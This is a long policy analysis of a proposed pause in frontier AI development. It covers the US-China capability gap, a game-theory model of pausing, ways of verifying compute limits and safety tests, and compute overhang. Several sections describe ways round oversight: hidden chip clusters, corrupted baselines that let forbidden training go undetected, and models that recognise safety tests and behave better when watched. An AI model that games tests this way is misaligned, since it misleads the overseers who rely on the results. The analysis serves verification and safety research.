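| What was measured | Gap before the pause | After six months |
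|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models, general ability, early 2026 | 4 months | China 2 months ahead |
| The same, on the stricter rule | 6 months | Level |
| Chinese models, general ability, average since 2023 | 7 months | US 1 month ahead |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months | US 2 months ahead |
| Open-weight models, hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | Between China 2 months ahead and US 1 month ahead |
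| GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Level, or US 1 month ahead |

On current figures, a six-month pause would erase most or all of the American lead but would not put China far ahead.

These gaps also measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward gap, the time the followers will need to reach the leaders' present level. A pause depends on the forward gap, which may be longer. In Epoch AI's data, the best open-weight score rose from 146.5 in December 2025 to 151.6 in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, closing the average gap of 8 points would take about seven months, not four. The calculation uses only two models, and each score has a margin of error of several points, so it is better evidence that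 the two gaps differ than of the size of either.

### Whether followers depend on leaders

Some supporters of a slowdown reply that Chinese developers would slow down too (s would fall below 1), because much of their progress comes from American companies. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose presenter favours making systems safe before building stronger ones, argues that China is keeping up but couldn't do so without American help. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China.

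One kind of help is distillation, in which a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests this can reduce the compute a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from them. Researchers have transferred much of one model's reasoning ability to another with only about 4 billion tokens.

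Nobody outside these companies can say how much they rely on distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected Z.ai of distilling GLM-5.2 from two American models. They had not proved it, and Z.ai didn't respond. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the difference in compute would by itself give the United States a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap. China's embassy called similar accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded. Nobody has observed AI development without distillation, so the 13-month figure depends on the assumptions used to convert compute into time.

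Followers also copy methods, and just knowing that something can be done helps them. Epoch AI points out that several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, and that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, seven months after its release.

There is good evidence on the other side. DeepSeek has invented its own techniques, and American companies can copy those too. A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers a reason to find efficient methods. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

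A pause would also leave the existing American models on sale, so Chinese developers could keep learning from them and catch up. Overtaking would be harder, because once they reached the frontier they would have nobody ahead to copy and would have to run their own experiments with a small fraction of the American compute. After a six-month pause, China seems more likely to be roughly level with the United States than clearly ahead. A pause of several years would be riskier, because China could use the time to build more and better chips.

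Events in autumn 2026 gave the dependence argument some support. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, and in November the United States made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Zhipu had allegedly delayed releases because it lacked chips, and that the gap could grow to nine months. DeepSeek, meanwhile, was trying to switch to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei.

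### The race as a game

Even a government that believed all this might hesitate to stop first. The game between two AI developers, with its choice to race or hold back, can also describe two governments. Here the invented payoffs differ a little, and the American one comes first in each pair:

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

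As in the developers' game, each government earns one point more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 points each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back.

Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous enough to cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. Let p be the probability, in American eyes, that China will pause. The expected payoffs are

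pausing: 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p

racing: 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Pausing is better when 1 + 2p > 2 + 0.5p, which simplifies to p > 2/3. A government should therefore pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will also pause is above two-thirds, and race if it thinks the probability is lower.

More generally, if the lone racer's payoff is T and T is below 3, pausing is better when p > 1/(4 − T). If T is 2, for example, p must exceed one-half. If T is 3 or more, pausing is not the better choice at any level of trust. This is why people who disagree about the danger of AI also disagree about China, even when they agree on how trustworthy its government is.

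The model leaves out a good deal:

- **Shared danger.** Two racers would run risks as well. If that lowers their payoffs from 2 to 1.5, the required confidence falls from two-thirds to one-half. But a catastrophe would also hurt a country that had paused, and if that lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.5, the threshold goes back up to two-thirds.
- **Time.** Governments don't choose once and for all. A country that is ahead can pause for a month, watch and start again, provided it can detect cheating in time. If that raises its payoff when cheated from 1 to 1.5, one-half is again enough.
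- **Unequal players.** The United States has more to lose from a pause because it leads, but it can also better afford to wait briefly.
- **Who decides.** Companies train the models, and their profits may not match the national interest.

American opponents of a pause usually ask whether anyone could trust China, but Chinese officials have just as much reason to doubt the United States. Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. El Financiero found that neither government was willing to slow down.

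### What China has signed and proposed

China has taken part in international work on AI safety from early on. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, it signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries, including all the G7 members. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberately or by accident. They promised to cooperate but set no limits.

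Two weeks before that summit, Xi Jinping had announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative. It supports human control of AI and testing based on risk level. It also calls for every country to have an equal say and opposes exclusive blocs, which is roughly how Beijing sees the G7. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai.

Xi gave a speech on AI in July 2026. The speakers on ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* heard it as a strong defence of open-source AI, with offers of cooperation to countries in Asia and along China's Belt and Road trade routes. Supporting open-source AI is hard to combine with a pause, since nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

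China regulates AI services at home more tightly than most G7 countries do. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output within the state's political limits. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Officials can use these requirements to delay a release. But the rules don't limit capability, and they exempt models that a company uses only for its own research, so they would not cover an accident like the one at OpenAI in July 2026.

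Chinese officials therefore have the means to restrain their companies and have publicly acknowledged the danger, but they have not offered to stop frontier training, either alone or jointly with the United States.

### The dialogue with the United States

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, which Trump's administration calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The White House said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). China called the talks an important pathway for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

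The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in a speech that the US and China were setting up a direct channel so that either could quickly warn the other about a serious AI incident. He also expected them to compare how they test advanced models before release. The Russian state news agency Sputnik covered the speech on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

The leaders themselves discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, within the time promised for an exchange. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted a report by the Chinese state agency Xinhua that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and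 keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session, or whether the comparison of testing methods has begun.

The military agreement is broader than the one Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in form because, according to VOA, it appeared in none of the written statements after the talks. Neither agreement affects how a company trains a model. The incident channel is more relevant to frontier development. It could slowly raise each side's estimate of p, since a government that reports its own accidents gives its rival some reason to believe it about other things.

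### Chips as leverage and as an obstacle

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. By November 2026 the best chip Chinese companies could buy under licence was Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

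These controls give the United States leverage because they slow Chinese developers and make racing alone less rewarding for them. The American government could also offer to relax the controls in return for a joint limit on training.

But the offer works only if China believes that the United States would relax the controls, and American officials have said little to suggest that it would. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who hears that, and then hears an American call for a pause, could reasonably conclude that the pause is meant to keep the United States ahead. If the controls will stay whatever China does, the offer gives China no reason to pause.

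The leverage may not last, either. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. Epoch AI thinks the gap in models is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and could widen, but is less certain about later years. A government that wants to trade the controls for an agreement would get better terms soon than in ten years.

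### Standards need fewer countries than a pause

Safety standards depend much less on China than limits on development do. If an American developer tests whether its agents can break out of a closed environment, and fixes what it finds, its agents become less likely to attack somebody, whatever Z.ai or Moonshot does. The work may take weeks, but the developer doesn't lose its lead. Governments can also hold foreign companies to such standards, because a Chinese developer that sells its models in Europe has to follow European law.

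Standards without China are weaker against deliberate misuse. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building attacks on a web browser's code, and the model never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, and anyone who downloads it can remove its safeguards. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 each. If G7 companies restrict a dangerous ability in their own models, an open-weight model without those restrictions may offer it four to seven months later. AISI treats that interval as time for defenders to prepare, which is useful but short.

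The G7 countries could also slow down a little without China. A two-month delay would leave the United States ahead by every government and Epoch AI estimate given here. But Dario Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels, which is longer than any current estimate of the lead, including the nine months that American restrictions might produce. To get that much time without falling behind, the United States would need either a much larger lead or China's agreement.

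## Whether anyone could check compliance

Asked about pausing dangerous AI development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which includes his answer, is a technical paper on one way to check whether the other country has paused. Each government would pause only if it were fairly sure the other would too, and the most direct way to become sure is to be able to catch cheating in time. Inspectors would have a fair chance of checking a limit on computing power, but would find it much harder to check that a model is safe.

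### Why compute is the usual thing to limit

Companies improve their models with more compute, better methods and better data. Methods and data are hard to police because anyone can copy them in seconds and keep them anywhere. The chips that provide compute are bulky, expensive and hard to make. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, argues that inspectors can therefore account for compute less intrusively than for methods or data.

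Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of that speed is a realistic average. A cluster of 10,000 manages

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with low precision because OpenAI has kept the figure secret. The cluster would need

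(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that such a cluster draws about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. They also note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips and that only three firms make the fast memory used with them. A government that wanted to track new chips would therefore have few factories to monitor.

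### How fast a fixed limit wears out

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of r each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute ÷ rᵗ

With r = 3 and t = 3.5, roughly the number of years from the open letter to autumn 2026, the divisor is about 47. Training a model as capable as GPT-4 then takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which the same 10,000 chips can perform in about 30 hours.

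If the letter had set its limit at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of "more powerful than GPT-4", inspectors could have checked compliance. But by autumn 2026 a developer could have stayed within that limit and still produced a model that would have taken nearly 10²⁷ FLOP to train in 2023. The letter's actual limit doesn't weaken as training becomes more efficient, because it refers to capability, but nobody can measure a model's capability before training it.

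Data centres have grown too. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one Microsoft site in Atlanta could already complete 23 GPT-4-scale training runs a month. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Lawmakers will have to raise a threshold as everyone trains larger models if they want it to cover only the few most advanced developers, or lower it as methods improve if they want to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach.

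The threefold rate is itself uncertain. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every 8.4 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a similar rate, based on how fast the price of running open-weight models has fallen after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

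Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, but warned that the method was quite unreliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, studied the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated algorithmic progress at 16 to 60 times a year from that data, then settled on a lower forecast after weighing other studies. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives one writer's best guess, based on the literature.

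| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | Time for GPT-4's capability on 10,000 H100s after 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 times | 43 hours |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | 3.2 times | 1.5 to 6.8 times | 23 hours |
| *A Rosetta Stone* | About 10 times | 2 to 400 times | 26 minutes |
| Epoch AI's writer | About 10 times | 2 to 50 times | 26 minutes |
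| MIRI's forecast | About 20 times | 2 to 200 times | 2 minutes |

The last column assumes each rate holds for the whole period, and the shortest times are hard to believe. Epoch AI's writer has a similar doubt about his own figure. A tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, even though GPT-2 is less than six years older and has a fairly similar design.

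This may be partly because the highest estimates include gains from distillation, which can't take anyone past a frozen frontier. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) also found that better methods save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If that holds at the scales that matter, a small hidden project would gain less from new methods than these averages suggest. But even at the slowest central estimate, a fixed limit becomes 32 times looser in three and a half years.

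### What the draft treaties ask for

Researchers have been drafting agreements since 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight more recent proposals. Only four set a compute limit above which training would be illegal, and those limits run from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

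MIRI's governance team wrote the strictest of the four. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition with these rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
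- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site.
- Members restrict research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect.
- Members use export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out, and may take stronger measures to disrupt a project.

Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of full speed, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in almost five years. Someone who hid that many chips could therefore get around the monitoring rule but would have great trouble breaking the ban.

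The research rule is meant to slow improvements in training methods, which reduce the compute needed to train a model. If that amount falls to a third each year, so does the size of the cluster that inspectors must find, until ordinary home computers are enough. A single invention can also cut it without warning. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

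This is a good argument, but a research rule would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher et al. (2026) list 28 possible ways to check compliance, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but concede that some aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. Questioning scientists about their ideas is far more intrusive than counting chips, and few democracies would accept it without much stronger evidence of danger. Scher et al. also say the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

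### The main ways of checking

Enforcing a limit on compute involves three tasks, and no single method does all of them well. Inspectors have to locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and find out what the chips they know about are being used for.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How intrusive it is | Whether it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | New chips that disappear on the way to a data centre | Chips sold before it began; what any chip is doing | Slightly: owners and locations | Private estimates only |
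| Satellite images | Large data centres that nobody has disguised | Small or disguised sites; the work inside | Hardly at all; needs no permission | Yes |
| Power monitoring | Large, steady use of electricity; with sensors on site, a change in the work | Small sites; from outside, the purpose of the computing | Slightly from utility records, more so on site | Records yes; on-site sensors are experimental |
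| Site inspection | Undeclared chips and tampering | Sites that nobody has identified | Very | Routine for nuclear sites, not for AI |
| On-chip records | What each chip has done | Chips that lack the feature or have weak security | Very, unless encryption hides the details | In part, but not securely enough |
| Review of training logs | False claims about a declared training run | Runs that nobody declared | Very: involves code and data | Experimental |
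| Whistleblowers | Any violation that employees know about | Secrets within a small, loyal group | Slightly for the company, but risky for the employee | Yes, with uneven legal protection |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) groups ten methods by the access they require. This helps with planning, because a government can start with satellites and intelligence before its rival has agreed to anything. Baker and colleagues add that a careful cheat will look for the weakest point, so excellent monitoring of known chips is of little use if nobody can find the hidden ones.

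### Finding hidden chips

A registry would record each chip's owner and location from the factory onwards. The nearest thing to one is a count by Epoch AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Most of the rest probably have traceable owners too. That leaves perhaps a million unaccounted for, a hundred times as many as in the GPT-4 example, though they are unlikely to be in one place.

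Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. A building with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or chillers that look too large for its size. A building with 1,000 needs about as much cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one open-source test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. This is only one analysis, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But nobody was trying to hide the test sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a disguised site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

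Whether that matters depends on where the limit is set. The largest run on Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, is xAI's Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about four and a half months for it, and such a site would be difficult to hide. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, about 11,000 chips could reach the same capability in the same time two years later, which is close to the smallest site that satellites reliably find. Newer, faster chips would reduce the number further. A limit near today's frontier therefore looks enforceable for a few years. A limit meant to stop anyone from reaching GPT-4's capability is probably too late already, because at the same rate of improvement a container with 100 chips could reach it in about four months.

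### Finding out what known chips are doing

Electricity records can show that a building uses a lot of power day and night, but from the outside AI training looks much like climate simulation or financial modelling. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from electricity records.

Sensors inside the building can do better. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that a chip drew while it was idle, training a model, or answering requests with an existing one. A program trained on readings from permitted work flagged readings that didn't match. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

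That's an impressive result for a cheap sensor, but if 10,000 chips each had one and the false alarm rate stayed the same, inspectors would get about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would have to combine the signals or accept slower detection. The program also needs a genuine recording of permitted work to learn from. If the operator gives it a corrupted one, it can miss forbidden training without any sign that something is wrong.

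Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a more direct check in the same month as the open letter:

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps records of the training run that produced the model.
3. An inspector collects snapshots from a sample of chips and checks them against those records.
4. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can gather a large number that never undergo this check.

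The inspector can check the records by repeating part of the calculation. This is the best check on a declared run, but the records contain the developer's most valuable secrets. Chips with *confidential computing*, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither can see, could reduce the risk of exposing those secrets. Several chip designers offer versions of it, but Baker and colleagues expect skilled attackers to get past the current ones. Alternatively, devices attached to the outside of the chips could record the data passing between chips. This would suit older chips better, though governments might need millions of the devices.

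Physical access therefore matters more in the short term. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, admitted that many of the ideal technical checks weren't yet feasible but argued that on-site inspectors could often take their place. Inspectors can confirm that a cluster is switched off even if they can't tell what it does when it is running.

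### Employees who might talk

Whistleblower schemes need no new technology. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of n people who know about a violation has an independent probability q of reporting it, the probability that somebody does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 287 people working on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 94%. With 20 people, it is 18%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a government running a secret project would choose people it trusted and frighten the others. Automation lowers the chance further by reducing the number of engineers a project needs, so relying on whistleblowers could become ineffective just as AI starts to do most AI research.

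Legal protection also depends on where people work. California protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and the Paris Call promises protected reporting channels. Neither would help an engineer in a secret Chinese or American military project.

### How long governments would have to respond

Detecting a violation is useful only if the other side can still respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their models but keep building data centres. One country starts six months behind. It would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because it can no longer learn from a leader that keeps advancing. That time shrinks as its computing power grows, falling to under six months after a two-year pause.

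The less time there is to respond, the more closely each country has to watch the other, until monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it means the two countries never agree.

These numbers come from invented payoffs and the assumption that compute doubles every six months, so they aren't a forecast. The mechanism is plausible, though, and suggests that a six-month pause would be much easier to police than a long one. A longer agreement could also limit production of new chips, which Baker and colleagues mention as a costly way to gain time.

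### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compare a country's declared uranium and plutonium with what they find, install cameras and seals, and check buildings against their plans for hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks for data centres. The agency's record is mixed. It has often learned of violations from national intelligence services, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. AI inspectors would face extra difficulties. Uranium leaves particles that a laboratory can identify years later, whereas a chip carries no trace of last month's work unless something recorded it. The computing power needed to reach a given AI capability also falls threefold every year, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. In both fields, inspectors need enough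 access to detect cheating without learning every secret, and governments tolerate more intrusion when they think the danger is greater, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) observes of security agreements generally.

### Checking how a model behaves

The G7 is much more likely to agree on safety standards than on a limit to compute. To check compliance with a safety standard, an inspector first has to confirm that the company uses the same model it tested, which the methods for examining declared training runs could establish. The inspector then has to judge whether the test results support the company's claims.

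One difficulty is that a model can answer the same request differently each time. If it misbehaves in none of n independent tests, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that

true failure rate < about 3 ÷ n

To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. A model that passes could still fail up to 100 times a day at a company whose agents perform a million tasks daily. The tests also have to resemble the tasks people will give the model.

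Tests of dangerous abilities have a different weakness in that they can underestimate a model. A model may fail to write a working cyberattack because it can't, or because the tester gave it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. A company that wants a low score has no reason to fix these problems.

### What the institutes' joint tests have achieved

Government testing institutes have been working on a common approach since November 2024. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members of their network, including Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. Five G7 countries are members, while Germany and Italy are covered only through the EU. The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called NAAIMES, a name that reflects a narrower focus on the science of measurement.

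The members have run three joint exercises:

- **Pilot, November 2024.** They tested one model, documented their methods and discussed how differences between them affected the results. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, they also ran the tests on two separate software platforms to see how well the tools worked together.
- **Languages, February 2025.** Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages, described in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
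- **Agents.** UK AISI names nine participants in this exercise, which aimed to develop common practices for testing agents. The United States isn't among them.

These exercises compared methods, so the results don't show how often the institutes would reach the same verdict on a model. Outside these exercises, British and American testers independently found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking, which is somewhat encouraging. But that difference was large, and a legal standard would have to deal with close cases.

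The members increasingly agree on how to run and report a test. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 they reached what CAISI called a "preliminary consensus" on automated evaluations, and in July 2026 the network published a best-practice guide that covers practical matters such as tracking results and debugging a faulty test (NAAIMES, 2026). This groundwork is valuable because a pass mark means little if two laboratories get different scores from the same model. The network has not agreed on a pass mark, and its members may not want to, since CAISI says it will use the discussions to advocate American interests.

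### Tests that a model can recognise

Developers have reported that some recent models remark during safety tests that they are probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices this, the test underestimates how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. Suppose the model notices a fraction a of the tests and always behaves well in those. Then

measured failure rate = (1 − a) × true failure rate

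If a model's true rate of unsafe behaviour is 2%, but it behaves safely whenever it recognises a test and it recognises 90% of them, the measured rate is 0.2%. A later model with the same true rate that recognises 99% of the tests would score 0.02% and seem ten times safer.

Public tests are an awkward basis for a common standard. Every country can inspect and repeat them, which is why the Paris Call's signatories want a shared store of them. But developers can also train their models on these tests, deliberately or by accident, and models may learn to recognise them. Secret tests avoid some of these problems, but a company that fails one will reasonably ask to see the questions, and a foreign government may suspect that the testers chose questions to favour their own companies.

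Governments could agree on a public testing method and keep changing the questions. Confidential computing would also help, because a tester could run questions on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Britain's institute has already tried this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, according to Baker and colleagues. This hides the questions from the developer, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed could also examine how a company trained its model and what the model did in everyday use. That evidence wouldn't depend on the model failing to detect a test.

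## Whether a pause would make AI safer

If every frontier developer stopped training and inspectors could confirm it, existing models would still be as dangerous as before. A pause would make AI safer only if the benefits of extra time for researchers, new institutions or lawmakers outweighed the harm from rivals catching up and unused chips and methods accumulating.

Those three groups work at very different speeds. Engineers can close a security hole in days. In 2023, Britain announced a permanent testing institute about six months after announcing a task force on frontier models. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The right length for a pause therefore depends on its purpose. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in August 2026 that pacing means giving laboratories "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however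 long that takes (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

Safety work continues without a pause, so only the additional work counts as a benefit of pausing. A pause adds some if it lets people work on safety instead of building the next model, or if it gives safety researchers time to finish their work before a more dangerous model exists.

### Compute overhang

During a pause in training, companies can keep installing chips and inventing better methods, then use them all at once when the pause ends. This unused capacity is called a compute overhang.

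Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, so a run that uses its chips twice as efficiently counts double. If the leading clusters grow 2.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, which is near the low end of the published estimates, effective compute grows over t years by a factor of

(2.5 × 3)ᵗ = 7.5ᵗ

| Length of pause | Increase stored up |
|---|---|
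| Two weeks | 1.08-fold |
| Six weeks | 1.3-fold |
| Six months | 2.7-fold |
| One year | 7.5-fold |
| Two years | 56-fold |

The model that a company trains after a six-month pause is no stronger than the one it would have had by then anyway, but the pause removes the models in between. Without a pause, a developer that trained a new model every two months would have taken three steps of about 1.4-fold each, and testers could have studied each model before the next one arrived. After a pause, they face the whole 2.7-fold increase at once. The objection to this sudden jump is reasonable, because people have learned most of what they know about how models misbehave by observing them.

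The same arithmetic bears out Zvi Mowshowitz's concession that a six-month pause would add little safety directly. If chips and methods accumulate at full speed, a dangerous ability due in month four arrives in month six, but one due in month nine still arrives in month nine. (This is too harsh, since it ignores the months a training run takes and the lessons that developers can learn only from large runs.)

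A pause that cuts investment does better on both counts. Suppose that during the six months clusters grew only 1.5-fold a year and methods improved twofold a year. The stored increase in effective compute would be √3, or about 1.7-fold, and the first new model would have less than two-thirds of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. Companies order chips and electricity long in advance, so a six-month pause would probably change their plans little. An indefinite halt would give investors much less reason to pay for the next cluster, so a long pause might store up less per month than a short one.

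AI systems that help with research could, however, increase the progress that builds up during a pause. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reported a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI doubled the speed at which methods improve, a threefold improvement each year would become ninefold, and six months would bring a threefold improvement. A ban on large training runs would not stop this, because existing models could still help with research.

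Governments could make the jump after a pause less abrupt by raising the limit on compute gradually. If developers could release one new model a month, each using at most 1.4 times the effective compute of the last, they would need about six months after a six-month pause to get back to where they would have been. Testers would see the model at each step, but someone would have to enforce the limits when every company was most impatient to catch up.

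### The six months after the letter

No laboratory adopted the pause requested in March 2023, so the following six months show how much governments and companies managed without one, but not what a pause achieves.

It is unclear which companies the pause would have stopped. OpenAI said it was not yet training GPT-5. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July 2023 and Meta released Llama 2 a week later, but neither clearly surpassed GPT-4. The most likely candidate is Google, which said in May that it was training Gemini. When it announced the finished model in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests.

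Meanwhile, apart from the G7's own work:

- Britain put £100 million into its task force in April and announced an international AI safety summit in June.
- The European Parliament added duties for the makers of general-purpose models to its version of the AI Act in June.
- Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House in July that they would have outsiders test models before release, protect unreleased parameters and develop watermarks. Eight more joined in September.
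- OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible less than a year later.
- Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research.

Several of these measures resemble items on the letter's list, such as outside audits and watermarks. But ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed politicians independently of the letter, and the EU had been working on its law since 2021. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That statement probably impressed ministers at least as much as the letter did.

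The letter's influence is clearest in Brussels, where twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act responded publicly on 17 April. They found parts of it alarmist but shared some of its concerns, and they asked for a summit of world leaders on very powerful AI. Britain hosted such a summit in November, although nobody has shown that it did so because of their request. The letter probably moved the subject up many agendas, but it is hard to credit it with any particular measure.

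The proposed six-month pause would have ended in late September, when the companies' promises were all voluntary and the European law was unfinished, so supporters would have had to ask for an extension. But the British institute that now tests frontier models grew out of work that began while training continued, which weakens the claim that institutions need a pause before they can start.

### The Asilomar moratorium

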